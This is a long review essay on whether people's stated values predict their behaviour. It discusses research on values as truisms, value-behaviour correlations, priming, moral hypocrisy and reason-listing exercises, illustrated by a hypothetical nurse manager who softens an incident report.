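In another of Blankenship's experiments, participants recalled a time when they had felt either confident or doubtful about the value of freedom. Doing so changed how sure they were about freedom but not how favourably they viewed it. People can evidently lose some confidence in a value and still like it as much as before.

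### How the finding has held up

Russo and her colleagues found 14 articles, published between 1998 and 2019, that described 25 experiments on changing people's values. Eight of the experiments tested the idea that values are truisms. Maio and Olson ran five of these, two of them with Bernard. Blankenship's team, the only one independent of Maio and Olson, ran the other three. The team attacked people's values or made people doubt them, and did not repeat the original task of listing reasons. The claim that listing reasons changes how people rate their values only when they lack supporting reasons rests largely on one experiment from 1998.

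The review's list of eight experiments omits another 2003 paper by Bernard, Maio and Olson, which Frost cites as evidence that both personal and societal values behave as truisms. That paper extends the original finding but comes from the same group of researchers. In *The Motivating Effect of Reasons on Pro-Environmental Behavior*, Hofstra (2024) found with 66 participants that listing reasons for environmental values did not make people offer more time to pick up litter. She did not test whether it changed their ratings.

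The hypothesis should apply most strongly to widely shared values. Russo and her colleagues expect reasoning to change these values more than others, because people have had little cause to reflect on them. By the same logic, someone who prizes power, which most people rank last, has probably had to justify it and should have better reasons ready. Most of the volunteers in the reviewed experiments were undergraduates, who have had less time than older people to hear their values challenged, so the results may exaggerate how much older people struggle to defend theirs.

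People's ratings of values also change for reasons other than a lack of arguments for those values. In one experiment in the review, people rated universalism as more important after watching scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. In another, people rated benevolence higher after thinking about their own death. A changed rating is therefore poor evidence that a value is a truism, unless giving people reasons for the value prevents the change.

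Maio notes that nobody followed up the participants who read the attacks on equality, so the effect may have worn off quickly. Russo and her colleagues distinguish temporary changes, in which a cue makes a value more prominent for a while, from lasting ones, which usually need repeated exposure. Hanel and his colleagues cite a 2016 argument by Manfredo and others that values are too deeply embedded in social and ecological conditions for deliberate efforts to change them across a whole society, though critics have disputed it. An essay could easily lower someone's rating of equality for a few hours without changing how she behaves the next day.

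### Strong feelings without arguments

A value can matter a great deal to someone who has no arguments for it. In Frost's account, Maio and Olson suggest that values get their importance from people's strong feelings about them and from memories of having acted on them. Maio recalls early data that fit this idea. Participants listed their reasons for values and rated their feelings about them, and a value's importance was closely related to the feelings but much less closely to the reasons. Maio cautions that the two are hard to compare because they have no common measure.

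As Maio observed in *Values* (2002), a prize lecture, people have strong feelings about the values they appeal to in public debates, and those values predict many of their attitudes and much of their behaviour. They don't seem to be just repeating what society expects, since the participants who listed reasons did so anonymously. When Maio and his colleagues asked people how far they *ideally* held a value and how far they thought they *ought* to, the two answers were close, but Western respondents leaned towards the personal ideal.

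Frost describes a 1996 study by Thomsen, Lavine and Kounios, who found that values had more mental associations than attitudes did. People may still lack reasons for their values, because many of these associations may be with things the value supports. For example, equality may bring to mind votes for women, fair pay and a quarrel over who got the larger slice of cake, but no argument for equality. A person with these associations would quickly notice unfairness but have trouble explaining what was wrong with it.

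How many people lack reasons also depends on what counts as a reason. To a religious participant, "God says we should help others" may be a complete answer. Someone who values other people's welfare for its own sake may have nothing to add to "because we should help others". If she added that others might then help her, she would be giving a different and more selfish motive. An interviewer who gets such an answer can learn more by offering a good argument against helping and listening to the reply.

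## How well stated values predict what people do

Someone who can't say why honesty matters may still be reliably honest. To test whether values guide behavior, psychologists ask many people how important various values are to them, measure how often they act in line with each one, and check whether those who rate a value as more important act in line with it more often.

Researchers usually report how well values predict behaviour as a correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise exactly in step. Suppose a value and a behaviour correlate at 0.3 and both follow a bell curve. Someone above average on the value then has about a 60 per cent chance of being above average on the behaviour, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 67 per cent. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) report in *Are value–behavior relations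 stronger than previously thought* that research has usually found weak to moderate links.

### Which values go with behaviour

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that the link between stated values and behavior was much stronger for some values than for others. Their three studies covered all ten values in Schwartz's circle. The studies compared how important people rated each value with how often they performed common acts chosen to express it. Each group of acts correlated most highly with the value it was meant to express.

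| Link with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Benevolence, which includes honesty, is in the bottom row, although people in most countries rate it as the most important of the ten values. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide its influence. Colleagues expect help and resent anyone who refuses it, so even people who care little about benevolence will help. Colleagues don't much mind whether someone takes up parachuting, so it's mostly people who want excitement who do it.

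If they are right, kindness may still motivate kind people, and the correlation is marginal because ordinary helpful acts do little to distinguish them from people who are merely polite. An interviewer would therefore learn little from whether Ruth files every incident report her hospital requires, and more from whether she has ever told a family about an error they would not have discovered. The correlation may also be marginal simply because nearly everyone rates benevolence highly, so the ratings differ too little to predict much.

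A single correlation for a whole sample can also hide differences between people. Lee and her colleagues estimated the link between a value and behaviour separately at different levels of importance, and found it stronger among people who rated the value highly. This makes sense if people act on a value only when it matters enough to them. Two people who care very little about tradition would then behave much alike, even if one cares slightly less. The pattern held even for spending on clothing and footwear, which people's circumstances heavily constrain. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior* (2024) reports that highly important values also have a stronger effect on later behaviour, including an effect of tradition and universalism on charitable donations.

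Average correlations therefore understate how well values predict the behavior of people committed to them. But it is hard to tell from ratings who is committed to a value as popular as honesty, because most people rate it highly.

Values concerned with other people are linked to behaviour fairly consistently across countries. Joyal‐Desmarais (2024), in *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, analysed four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries. Concern for others generally went with more prosocial and less antisocial behaviour and attitudes. A focus on oneself tended to go with more of both the prosocial and the antisocial, and its link with prosocial outcomes varied substantially between nations. An ambitious person might donate to a hospital or cheat on her taxes, so it is harder to guess from her ambition how she will treat other people. These results combine attitudes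 with behaviour, however, and reporting an attitude is easier than changing one's conduct. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis, also found that prosocial and antisocial behaviour share some motives and differ in others.

### What self-reports do to the figures

In most of this research, people report both their own values and their own behaviour. Someone who wants to seem kind may exaggerate both how much she values kindness and how often she visits sick friends, so her two answers will match even if she visits nobody. *Values, psychological perspectives* (2015) also questions whether people can make explicit judgements about what they value at all.

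Imperfect memory can inflate the correlation even when people aren't trying to impress anyone. Few people can count the promises they kept last year, so someone who thinks of herself as dependable may estimate the number from that belief, which also produced her rating of dependability. The questions about values and behavior can also overlap. Skimina and colleagues list "Do risky things for the thrill of it" among the acts that express stimulation, and anyone who has just said that excitement matters to her has already answered part of that question.

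Imprecise questionnaires have the opposite effect, and can account for part of the apparent gap between values and behaviour. A scale's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well its items agree with one another. In one of Skimina and colleagues' studies, reliability was only 0.52 for personal security but 0.86 for protecting nature. Even if researchers measured behaviour perfectly, the correlation they found would be the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability. If the true correlation were 0.4 for both values, they would find about 0.29 for security and 0.37 for nature.

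Skimina and her colleagues also tried to reduce the problem of memory by asking about behaviour in two ways. In their retrospective study, 703 people reported how often they had done 209 everyday things over a year. The list came from an inventory of leisure and daily activities that was not designed with values in mind. For each value, the researchers discussed the ten acts that correlated most highly with it. Selecting the highest correlations inflates the results a little, because the ten highest of 209 correlations in a sample of this size would average about 0.08 by chance. For comparison, in an earlier study of personality traits that used a similar list, the ten acts most closely related to each trait had average correlations ranging from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion.

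In the real-time study, researchers contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. Participants described in their own words what they had been doing for the past fifteen minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them while they did it. They reported 9,416 acts, an average of about 25 per person. Both studies found meaningful links between values and daily life.

Faulty memory is much less of a problem in the real-time reports, but we can't tell from them how much it inflated the retrospective correlations, because the two studies used different questions about values. People in the retrospective study said what mattered to them in general, while those in the real-time study said what mattered during a particular activity. A father who has been reading to his daughter may be describing what he was doing when he says that caring for his family was important to him at that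 moment. We also can't tell from his answer whether a general statement about family, made a month earlier, would have predicted that he would read to her.

Friends and colleagues can report on a person's behaviour without sharing her wish to look good, although they may have heard her talk about her values. Researchers can also ask people to make choices. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* compared 1,655 university students' value ratings with their choices between ways of dividing points with someone else. Students who favoured outcomes that were good for both people scored higher on benevolence, universalism and conformity than students who put themselves first or tried to get more than the other person. These choices are better evidence than another self-description, but dividing points demands much less than giving up an afternoon to help a colleague.

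### One act and many acts

Researchers can also make the gap between values and action look too large by testing values against a single act. In *Don't Mind the Gap Between Values and Action*, a briefing for campaigners, Maio (2011) agrees that values predict specific acts poorly. People who care deeply about the environment still eat meat or fly on holiday. But he argues that the gap narrows when researchers add up many acts relevant to the same value.

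A single act has many causes. An environmentalist may fly because her mother lives abroad, or drive because the last bus leaves at six. Those reasons don't affect whether she insulates her house or repairs her clothes, but her concern for the environment is relevant to all of these choices. So those particular reasons matter less when researchers look at all of her choices together.

Suppose a value correlates at 0.15 with each of many acts, and the acts correlate at 0.15 with one another. The value then correlates at 0.31 with a person's total over ten acts and at 0.37 with the total over fifty. The correlation stays below 0.39 however many acts researchers add. Adding up acts can more than double the correlation and still leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Maio's conclusion that values are likely to be the most important predictor of overall conduct could still be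 right, since other predictors may do worse.

One softened report is thus weak evidence against Ruth, and twenty would be much stronger evidence. But a total can also mislead. If Ruth reports honestly on broken equipment, late deliveries and missing linen, and softens her account only when one of her staff is at fault, she will score high for honesty but be unreliable in the cases patients most need to know about. An interviewer should look at which reports she softened as well as how many.

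### When the value does not come to mind

Even a well-measured value will fail to predict what people do if they don't think of it when they act. Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland (2002), in *Motivated Decision Making*, proposed that a value affects a choice when something has activated it in the person's mind and it is central to how she sees herself. To test this with environmental values, they had some participants first do an apparently unrelated task that brought the environment to mind. Everyone then chose between television sets that differed in several respects, including their effect on the environment. The reminder led people to give environmental information more weight and to choose greener sets, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw themselves.

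By this test, a forgotten value can still be sound. If Ruth writes honest reports whenever someone reminds her that the family will read them, honesty matters to her and she needs a better form. If reminders make no difference, her statement looks much more like a platitude. It also does if she needs a reminder every time, because a value that never occurs to her unprompted does little to guide her, however sincerely she holds it. In three experiments on decisions, Frost also found that the situation affects whether people use their values or decide based on consequences unrelated to those values.

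Verplanken and Holland relied on priming, in which experimenters expose people to words or ideas without telling them that these are relevant to what comes next. Priming has a poor replication record. In a well-known 2001 experiment, John Bargh and his colleagues found that people did better at a word search after seeing words such as "compete" and "succeed". Christine Harris and her colleagues reported in 2013 that they had twice failed to reproduce such effects.

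Some of the evidence is positive. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or goal, and found a small average effect on behaviour of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for goals that people valued more, which fits Verplanken and Holland's account. Weingarten's team thought that selective publication had inflated the average only slightly, but we can't infer from an average that any particular experiment would replicate. Testing Verplanken and Holland's result also requires a larger sample than most, because the result is a difference between two groups in how much the reminder affected them. It is reasonable to believe that people sometimes forget their values, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much a brief reminder helps.

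### When the act does not look like a case of the value

Ruth may have had honesty in mind but not thought it was relevant to the report. Maio treats a value as a mental category whose members, called value instantiations, vary in how typical they are. Treating men and women equally is a typical instance of equality, while treating left-handed and right-handed people equally is an unusual one. Experiments have found that prompting people to think of typical instances affects their behaviour more than prompting them to think of unusual ones.

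In four experiments, Frost similarly found that abstract values affected behaviour through concrete instances of those values in the particular setting, rather than directly. People who agree that equality matters may therefore still treat others unfairly in a situation where no example of equality occurs to them.

People in different places also typically express the same value in different ways. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which saving water was a typical way of caring for the environment in Brazil but not in Britain, while the reverse was true of choosing a greener way to travel. A researcher who measured only water use could easily conclude that British environmentalists did not mean what they said.

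Ponizovskiy and his colleagues think that typicality explains only how strong a link is. They propose that its direction depends on value-instantiating beliefs, which are beliefs about whether a particular act serves or harms a particular value. The same value can therefore lead to opposite choices. Someone who values nature will want an electric car if she believes that electric cars are better for the environment, and will dislike them if she believes they do more damage than other cars. People who care about their health have reason to accept a polio vaccine if they think it is safe, and to refuse it if they think it is dangerous.

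They tested this in an online experiment with 1,724 people and three sets of short stories about a choice. Participants read a description that presented a behaviour neutrally, as serving a value, or as working against that value. They then said whether they thought the behaviour served the value, how they felt about it and whether they intended to do it. In all three trials, this belief strongly affected how closely people's values were linked to their attitudes and intentions, and it determined whether the link was positive or negative.

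This is stronger evidence than the priming experiments, because the descriptions openly gave participants a reason to connect the act with the value. But the experimenters measured intentions, and people often fail to do what they intend. The descriptions also gave participants a connection they might not have made themselves.

Beliefs of this kind could explain some of the differences between countries found in surveys. Ponizovskiy and his colleagues cite research in which the link between people's values and their place on the political left or right was reversed in post-communist countries. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that "left" and "right" mean different things there. Other researchers used general knowledge to predict how the link between religion and values would vary. As they predicted, religious people tended to value conformity and tradition in countries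 where church and state were on good terms, but where the two were in conflict this link was weaker and religion went along with universalism more. Neither group tested whether individuals' beliefs accounted for these differences, which is why the experiment was needed.

If Ruth thinks a report is honest as long as every sentence in it is true, her statement may be accurate. She acted on honesty as she understands it, and the listener misunderstood her. The interviewer can disagree with her definition, but should not record that the value had no effect.

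This defence is suspect if her understanding of honesty changes whenever it suits her. Suppose she calls her own omission honest but would call the same omission by another manager a cover-up. She is then deciding what counts as honest after deciding what to do, so no report she writes could conflict with the value. Her statement would be a platitude even though she could give many examples of honest conduct.

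### When something else matters more

People also act against a value because they care about something else. Skimina and her colleagues cite earlier work that found that values on one side of Schwartz's circle promote an act while those on the opposite side inhibit it. To predict whether someone will help others, a forecaster therefore needs to know how much that person values success or status, as well as how much they value helping.

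Experimenters have tried to cause such a conflict directly. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues primed some people with achievement values and others with benevolence values. The achievement group did better at puzzles but gave the experimenter less help, while priming benevolence had the opposite effect. In two other experiments, people primed with security values cleaned more and showed less curiosity, and priming self-direction values again had the opposite effect.

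These results fit Schwartz's circle well, since the theory predicted both the losses and the gains. But they depend on priming, and the puzzle result extends the line of work that Harris and her colleagues could not reproduce. They are better treated as an illustration of how values might compete than as proof that a few words can change which value people act on.

In an older experiment without hidden cues, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered him some help, compared with 10 per cent of those told they were late. The half who were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan helped somewhat more often than the others, but with so few students the difference could have been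 due to chance.

Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students had noticed the man and felt torn between helping him and helping the experimenter, who was relying on them to arrive. Others may not have realized that he needed help until they had passed him. An observer could not have told which students had chosen one obligation over another and which had never considered helping.

A value can be outweighed and still be more than a platitude, as long as it carried some weight, so a listener should revise Ruth's ranking before discarding the value. But if she sets honesty aside to spare the nurse's feelings, then to have a quiet afternoon, and then to fill in a slightly shorter form, it has too little weight to guide her.

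### When people want to look fair at no cost

Batson later studied a less flattering explanation, which he called moral hypocrisy. People may want to appear moral, to themselves as well as to others, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. This differs from a value losing out to a stronger one, because a person who wants only to appear fair will stop being fair as soon as she can do so without looking bad.

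In experiments reported in *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997), each participant assigned one task to herself and another to a second person, whom she would not meet. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The second person did not exist, but participants were told that this person would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. When participants simply chose, 16 out of 20 gave themselves the better task, although hardly any of them said afterwards that this was the most moral thing to do.

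The experimenters then gave 20 other participants a coin, and told them that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the better task, for example by flipping the coin. Ten of them flipped it, in private. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, the same number as among the ten who did not flip. If all ten had followed a single fair flip, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%. Some of them must have flipped again, or decided which side was theirs after seeing the result.

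Batson's group also asked participants about their sense of moral responsibility. Those who scored higher were more likely to flip the coin, but among participants who flipped it, higher scorers were no more likely to give the other person the better task. A researcher who recorded only the coin flips would have reported that moral values predict fair behaviour, even though the scores did not predict whether people accepted the result of the fair procedure.

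The groups were so small that one participant changing her mind would have shifted these percentages by ten points. But the pattern appeared again in *Moral Hypocrisy*, which Batson and other colleagues published in 1999. They labelled the two sides of the coin so that nobody could mistake the result, and more than 80 per cent of those who flipped it still ended up with the better task. When participants sat facing a mirror, half of those who flipped got the better task. Batson's explanation was that the mirror made people compare their behaviour with their own standards, so that they could no longer cheat without noticing.

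This explanation for the gap, more than the others, implies that a value statement is a platitude. The speaker approves of fairness and may believe she practises it, but it only leads her to make her conduct look fair. Stating the value can even help her keep cheating. Frost describes Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation, which holds that affirming a value lets people keep thinking well of themselves when they do something that might threaten that opinion. After softening the report, Ruth could tell her colleagues how much honesty means to her and feel better about what she left out.

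The mirror result suggests that even such a person has a standard she can be held to. Ruth may complete every incident form on time and follow each step of the hospital's procedure, as the students followed the procedure with the coin. If the forms always clear her ward, an interviewer should ask how she reached her findings.

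## Asking people for their reasons

If Ruth softened the report because she had no answer to a frightened nurse, the obvious remedy is to have her prepare some. An interviewer can ask her to write down why honesty matters and why it might not. There is some evidence that a few minutes of this makes people more likely to act on a value. There is also evidence that it makes their stated attitudes predict their behaviour less well, so the interviewer should decide beforehand whether she wants to help Ruth act on her values or measure them.

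### Running the exercise

For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *The Motivating Effects of Reasons, in a Pro-Environmental Behavior Context*, Korver (2025) adapted a short task from Maio and colleagues. Participants had to explain why they considered things such as preventing pollution and respecting nature "either important or unimportant as guiding principles in your life". They were told to give as much detail and as many reasons as possible, and had five minutes for each value. They wrote about tradition first, to disguise which value the experimenters were studying.

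The words "or unimportant" matter because someone asked only "Why is honesty important?" will write a speech in its favour. People can talk themselves into an opinion by arguing for it, as the participants did when Strandberg and his colleagues secretly altered their answers. The two-sided question also lets Ruth write down the objections that would influence her on the ward.

The interviewer then sorts the person's statements, which quickly shows whether a full page contains any reasons. *Exploring the Impact of Cognitive Support on Biospheric Values* (Landewe, 2025), a thesis from the same student project, followed the 2001 procedure and used three categories: reasons for the value, reasons against it, and statements that give no reason. Two raters working separately agreed on 94 per cent of the statements, so the sorting doesn't seem to need much expertise.

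### The two experiments of 2001

Maio and colleagues first tried the exercise with equality. They measured behaviour with minimal groups, in which experimenters divide strangers into two groups on some trivial basis, such as which of two painters they prefer. Each participant then shares out points between an anonymous member of her own group and an anonymous member of the other. She gains nothing herself, but people often favour their own group, for example by giving it 13 points out of 20. Participants who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality treated the two groups more equally than those whom the experimenters had only primed with the value.

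The second experiment measured helpfulness by how much time participants would volunteer. According to Hofstra, who reused the scale, they could offer nothing, 10 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour or two hours. Participants who had thought about their reasons for valuing helpfulness were more helpful than those who had rated their positive feelings about it. On this scale, a few people can have a large effect on the average. In a group of 34, three people who switch from half an hour to two hours raise the average by about eight minutes, even if nobody else changes their answer.

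In both experiments, the comparison group also thought about the value. If that group had done nothing, the people who wrote reasons might have behaved better only because the task reminded them of equality or helpfulness. The television experiment suggested that a reminder alone can change some people's choices. Because both groups got the reminder, the experimenters can attribute the remaining difference to thinking about reasons, which only one group did.

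The second experiment does this more convincingly. Priming is unreliable, and if it failed to bring equality to mind, the first experiment compared people who had thought about equality with people who had not. But people cannot rate their feelings about helpfulness without thinking about it.

But giving reasons also takes more effort than ticking a scale, and it may commit people more strongly. Someone who has just explained at length why helpfulness matters may then feel awkward offering no time. Landewe suggests this might explain why people who wrote more reasons tended to volunteer for longer.

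Reasons also tend to come with examples. People asked why equality matters may think of a woman who earns less than the man at the next desk, and the example may affect them more than the argument. In the 2009 experiments by Maio and colleagues, typical examples of equality worked better than unusual ones, both when participants wrote reasons for valuing equality in those examples and, in three experiments, when they only read about them. Typical examples can therefore have an effect without reasons, and reasons seem to do less when they concern an unusual case. An interviewer who wants Ruth to act on her reasons for being honest should ask about incident reports, since reasons for honesty on a tax return may not help her on the ward.

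### Related values and health

Later researchers tried the exercise with other values. Hofstra describes work by Karremans on honesty and loyalty in which people behaved more honestly after thinking about their reasons. Korver adds that Karremans found an effect on related values as well as the one people had written about.

This is encouraging for someone who wants to promote kindness in general, but it could be a problem for Ruth. Honesty and loyalty both fall under benevolence on Schwartz's circle, and she softened the report, perhaps partly out of loyalty to her nurse. If writing about honesty strengthens both values, she could leave the interview more committed to each but no better able to choose between them. Some reasons, such as "People have to be able to rely on each other," would support both telling the family the truth and standing by a colleague.

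Health is a value that people have to act on every day, often when they would rather not. Tapper, Jiga-Boy and colleagues (2014), in *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an Internet-Based Healthy Eating Program*, report that people often lack reasons for valuing health too, whether or not they live healthily. In an earlier study, they had some participants think about their reasons, then followed everyone's eating for seven days. The two groups differed by 0.92 points on a measure with a standard deviation of 1.51, or about 0.6 standard deviations. That is close to the effect Bernard and his colleagues found when people prepared a defence of equality, but it was measured over a week of behaviour instead of a single choice.

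The team then built the exercise into a six-month online programme and tested it with 100 adults. Everyone logged on weekly to record what they ate. Half also spent five minutes on why health was important or unimportant to them, thought about their hopes and worries for their health, received feedback on their diet, and made specific plans for changing it. Among the 92 people in the main analysis, fruit and vegetable intake rose from 3.7 to 4.1 cups in this group and fell from 3.6 to 3.4 in the group that only kept records. Saturated fat and added sugar intake fell substantially in both groups, with no sign that the programme made a difference.

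This is weak evidence for the reasons exercise. The result for fruit and vegetables only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and was one of three main outcomes, so chance is a more likely explanation than the p-value suggests. The weekly data suggested that the change came from the motivational tasks and the later maintenance phase, but the motivational tasks combined the reasons with dietary feedback and the hopes and worries.

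The pattern also fits poorly with the theory behind the programme. Tapper and her colleagues believe that people without reasons for a value act on it only when doing so is fairly easy. Cardiff University's *Values and health* (2014), which describes the project, gives resisting fatty food as an example of a difficult case. On this theory, reasons should have helped most with fat and sugar, but the two groups did not differ there. Recording their meals may have led both groups to cut down so much that the programme could add little.

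These studies extend the 2001 experiments without repeating them. The closest attempt to repeat them is the Groningen student project of 2024–25, which found that writing reasons had no effect on how much time people volunteered for a litter-pick. The theses by Hofstra, Korver and Landewe appear to analyse the same small online dataset, with 66, 72 and 75 people after exclusions, so they count as one result. People who wrote reasons offered about eight to eleven minutes less than the others, though Hofstra's margin of error includes a gain of up to nine minutes.

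The exercise may have failed because participants wrote too few reasons. Landewe counted fewer than one supporting reason per person on average, so many participants probably gained little support for the value. Those who wrote more reasons also volunteered more time (a correlation of 0.43 among about 30 people), and Landewe notes that Maio and colleagues had found a similar link for helpfulness. But people who already care about the environment can probably think of more reasons to protect it and would have volunteered for longer anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that writing more reasons leads to more action.

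### When giving reasons misleads

The psychologist Timothy Wilson has found that when people analyse their reasons, their stated attitudes can become a worse guide to what they do. In a 1993 experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, students looked at posters and chose one to take home. Those who first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the other students, and were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later.

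Wilson's explanation appears in a summary of one of his research grants on Grantome. When people think about their reasons, they focus on their thoughts and beliefs about a thing and report an attitude that reflects them. Their behaviour still depends more on their feelings, so it no longer matches the attitude they report. For example, a student explaining why she likes a poster may give too much weight to the fact that it matches her curtains, because that is easier to put into words than what pleases her about the picture.

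Values should be especially vulnerable to this effect, because the feelings and memories that Maio and Olson think values rest on are hard to turn into arguments. Ruth may care about honesty because a doctor once lied to her mother, but write that honesty promotes efficient teamwork. In a grant proposal, Wilson planned to test whether the effect depends on how much people know about the subject, how long they reflect, and whether their attitude came from feelings or beliefs. If the effect is strongest for attitudes that came from feelings, asking for reasons may produce the least reliable answers about the values people feel most strongly.

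Maio and Olson's 1998 work offers some support for this, since high self-monitors' ratings became less predictive once they had listed reasons. More broadly, Gascón notes in *Why Did You Really Do It?* that many actions do not depend on the reasons people give for them afterwards.

### How the same exercise can do both

An exercise could make people's statements about a value less reliable and yet make them act on it more. Wilson measured how well people's attitudes matched their behaviour, whereas Maio and his colleagues measured how much people did on average. The match can get worse while the average rises, as it does for these four invented people, who rate helpfulness out of 7 and then offer some of their time.

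| Person | Rating without the exercise | Minutes offered | Rating after the exercise | Minutes offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Ben | 5 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Cara | 6 | 30 | 7 | 45 |
| Dev | 7 | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| Average | 5.5 | 25 | 5.5 | 40 |

Without the exercise, the ratings perfectly predict how many minutes each person offers. After it, everyone offers 15 minutes more, but the correlation between ratings and minutes falls from 1 to about 0.26. Dev thought of only weak reasons and lowered his rating, yet he still offers the most time. The average rating does not change, which fits the earlier finding that people behaved more fairly after listing reasons for equality but did not consider equality more important.

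The example shows that the two findings are compatible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would offer the extra 15 minutes. If behaviour simply followed feelings, as in Wilson's account, new reasons should not have changed it, so the reasons must have some effect of their own.

Reasons could make the value seem better founded. In Korver's summary of the 2001 paper, participants became convinced that helpfulness was rational and not merely ideological, and the more rational it seemed to them, the more they helped. This is the explanation we would expect from Maio and Olson's hypothesis.

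People may also act more readily when they can defend what they are doing. Westaby (2005), in *Behavioral Reasoning Theory*, argues that reasons affect intentions because they help people justify their actions and so protect their self-worth. Frost found a related effect in hypothetical decisions, where consequences unrelated to the value influenced participants less when they reasoned from principles and had to explain themselves. If Westaby is right, a reason can change what Ruth does even if it had nothing to do with why she valued honesty, and a good reason for *softening* reports would make that easier for her too. The nurse's plea may have worked this way, by giving Ruth a justification she could accept.

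The 2009 experiments suggest that examples could also cause part of the effect. Nobody has shown how much each cause contributes, and all of them may affect the same person.

An interviewer can allow for the difference between Wilson's findings and Maio's without knowing what explains it. She should ask Ruth how important honesty is before the exercise, and treat any new rating Ruth gives just after it as provisional. She can ask again a week later, when the reasons that came to mind most easily are less fresh. If she wants to predict what Ruth will do when nobody intervenes, it may be better to skip the exercise, since it could change Ruth's behaviour.

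### What Ruth writes

Suppose Ruth spends ten minutes on the question and writes five things about honesty:

- "Honesty is the foundation of trust."
- "I was brought up to tell the truth."
- "I can't stand managers who cover things up."
- "If we leave out that the nurse decided to skip the check, nobody will ask why people skip it, and the next patient could die."
- "If staff see a colleague blamed in a report, they'll stop reporting their own mistakes."

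Her upbringing explains where the value came from but gives her no reason to keep it. Her dislike of cover-ups shows that she feels strongly about honesty, but it gives a nurse who doesn't share that feeling no reason to agree with her.

The sentence about trust is a merely plausible reason. A banker or a marriage counsellor could say the same thing, and it doesn't help Ruth decide what to write in the report. If nobody finds out about the skipped check, the softened report will probably protect families' trust in the ward better than an honest one would. Ruth could have had this reason in mind while she left out the nurse's decision.

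The interviewer can test this reason by asking Ruth to suppose that families would trust the ward just as much whatever the reports said. Would she still want the skipped check included? If she says yes, her support for honest reports does not depend on trust alone, and the interviewer should ask what else is behind it. Trust may still matter to her, because she may have several reasons, any of which would be enough. If she says no, her concern may be the ward's reputation. The question is also hypothetical, so her answer has no consequences for her.

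The sentence about the next patient passes more easily. It concerns this kind of report, explains what goes wrong if the report omits the nurse's decision, and gives Ruth something to say under pressure. The interviewer can play the nurse: "I'd been on since six, the patient's fine, and this could finish my career." A remark about the foundation of trust will not help Ruth much. But she can take the nurse's position seriously by replying that the hospital will only do something about exhausted nurses skipping checks if it knows that one did.

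Her last sentence is a good reason against full honesty. If the interviewer had asked only why honesty matters, Ruth might have kept this reason to herself and acted on it at the next incident. Now she can try to answer it, perhaps by describing the decision to skip the check without naming the nurse. She may also conclude that a report can be honest without saying who was at fault. That would change what she means by honesty, and the interviewer should record the change along with her reasons.

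She may have first thought of the next patient during those ten minutes. If so, the reason could still help her with the next report, but the interviewer would learn nothing from it about what she was thinking when she wrote the last one.

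## Asking what people attended to in past choices

An interviewer can ask Ruth what she was looking for as she wrote the report. Ruth might say that she kept rereading the draft for anything untrue, or for anything that would get the nurse into trouble. Neither answer mentions honesty, but the interviewer would learn more about the report from either one than from "honesty matters most to me." Such questions mainly help when people state values to please an audience, but they also suit people who have never worked out what a value requires, because the questions are hard to answer in general terms.

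The questions assume that a value someone acts on affects which options they notice. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, gives the example of saying something witty to colleagues. The speaker chose that remark over silence, but he had already made a bigger choice when he decided to look for witty things to say. If he had been looking for ways to help, he would have had different remarks to choose from. Edelman calls this kind of standing decision an attentional policy, which in practice is a criterion someone attends to when making a certain kind of choice.

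Attention is limited, so these policies compete for it. Edelman would like his words to be kind, precise, tactful and inspiring, but he can't look for all of those qualities in the same sentence. The list of things a person looks for in a given setting has to be short, even though she can agree with any number of value statements.

### Which criteria count as values

People look for many things that they don't especially value. In an example from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend looks for one that is open and where they can talk intimately. Only the wish for intimacy counts as a value. The paper credits this distinction to the philosopher Charles Taylor and defines values as criteria used in choice that are "not merely instrumental", meaning that they matter as more than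 a means to something else.

Taylor's own distinction is a little different. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates it with someone eating ice cream at the beach. If she picks vanilla over strawberry because she feels like it, that is weak evaluation. If she abandons the ice cream to save a drowning child, she is evaluating strongly, because she considers saving a life worthier than enjoying a treat. Strong evaluation appeals to standards that people think hold whatever they happen to want, so she couldn't justify no longer caring about drowning children by saying she didn't feel like it, as she could if she stopped choosing vanilla.

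If Ruth likes vanilla, she wants the taste for its own sake, so a filter that removes only instrumental criteria would keep it, although Taylor would call it weak evaluation. Klingefjord and his colleagues come closer to Taylor's distinction by requiring that the criterion express something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". An interviewer can also borrow Taylor's test and ask Ruth what she would think of herself if she stopped looking for what the criterion describes. If she wouldn't mind, the criterion is probably just a taste.

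People's strong evaluations need not be admirable. Owen Flanagan objected that, if the idea is taken this broadly, a person convinced that her fashion sense or social class is superior would be a strong evaluator. Meijer replies that this is indeed Taylor's point. An interviewer using the method should expect to find some values she dislikes.

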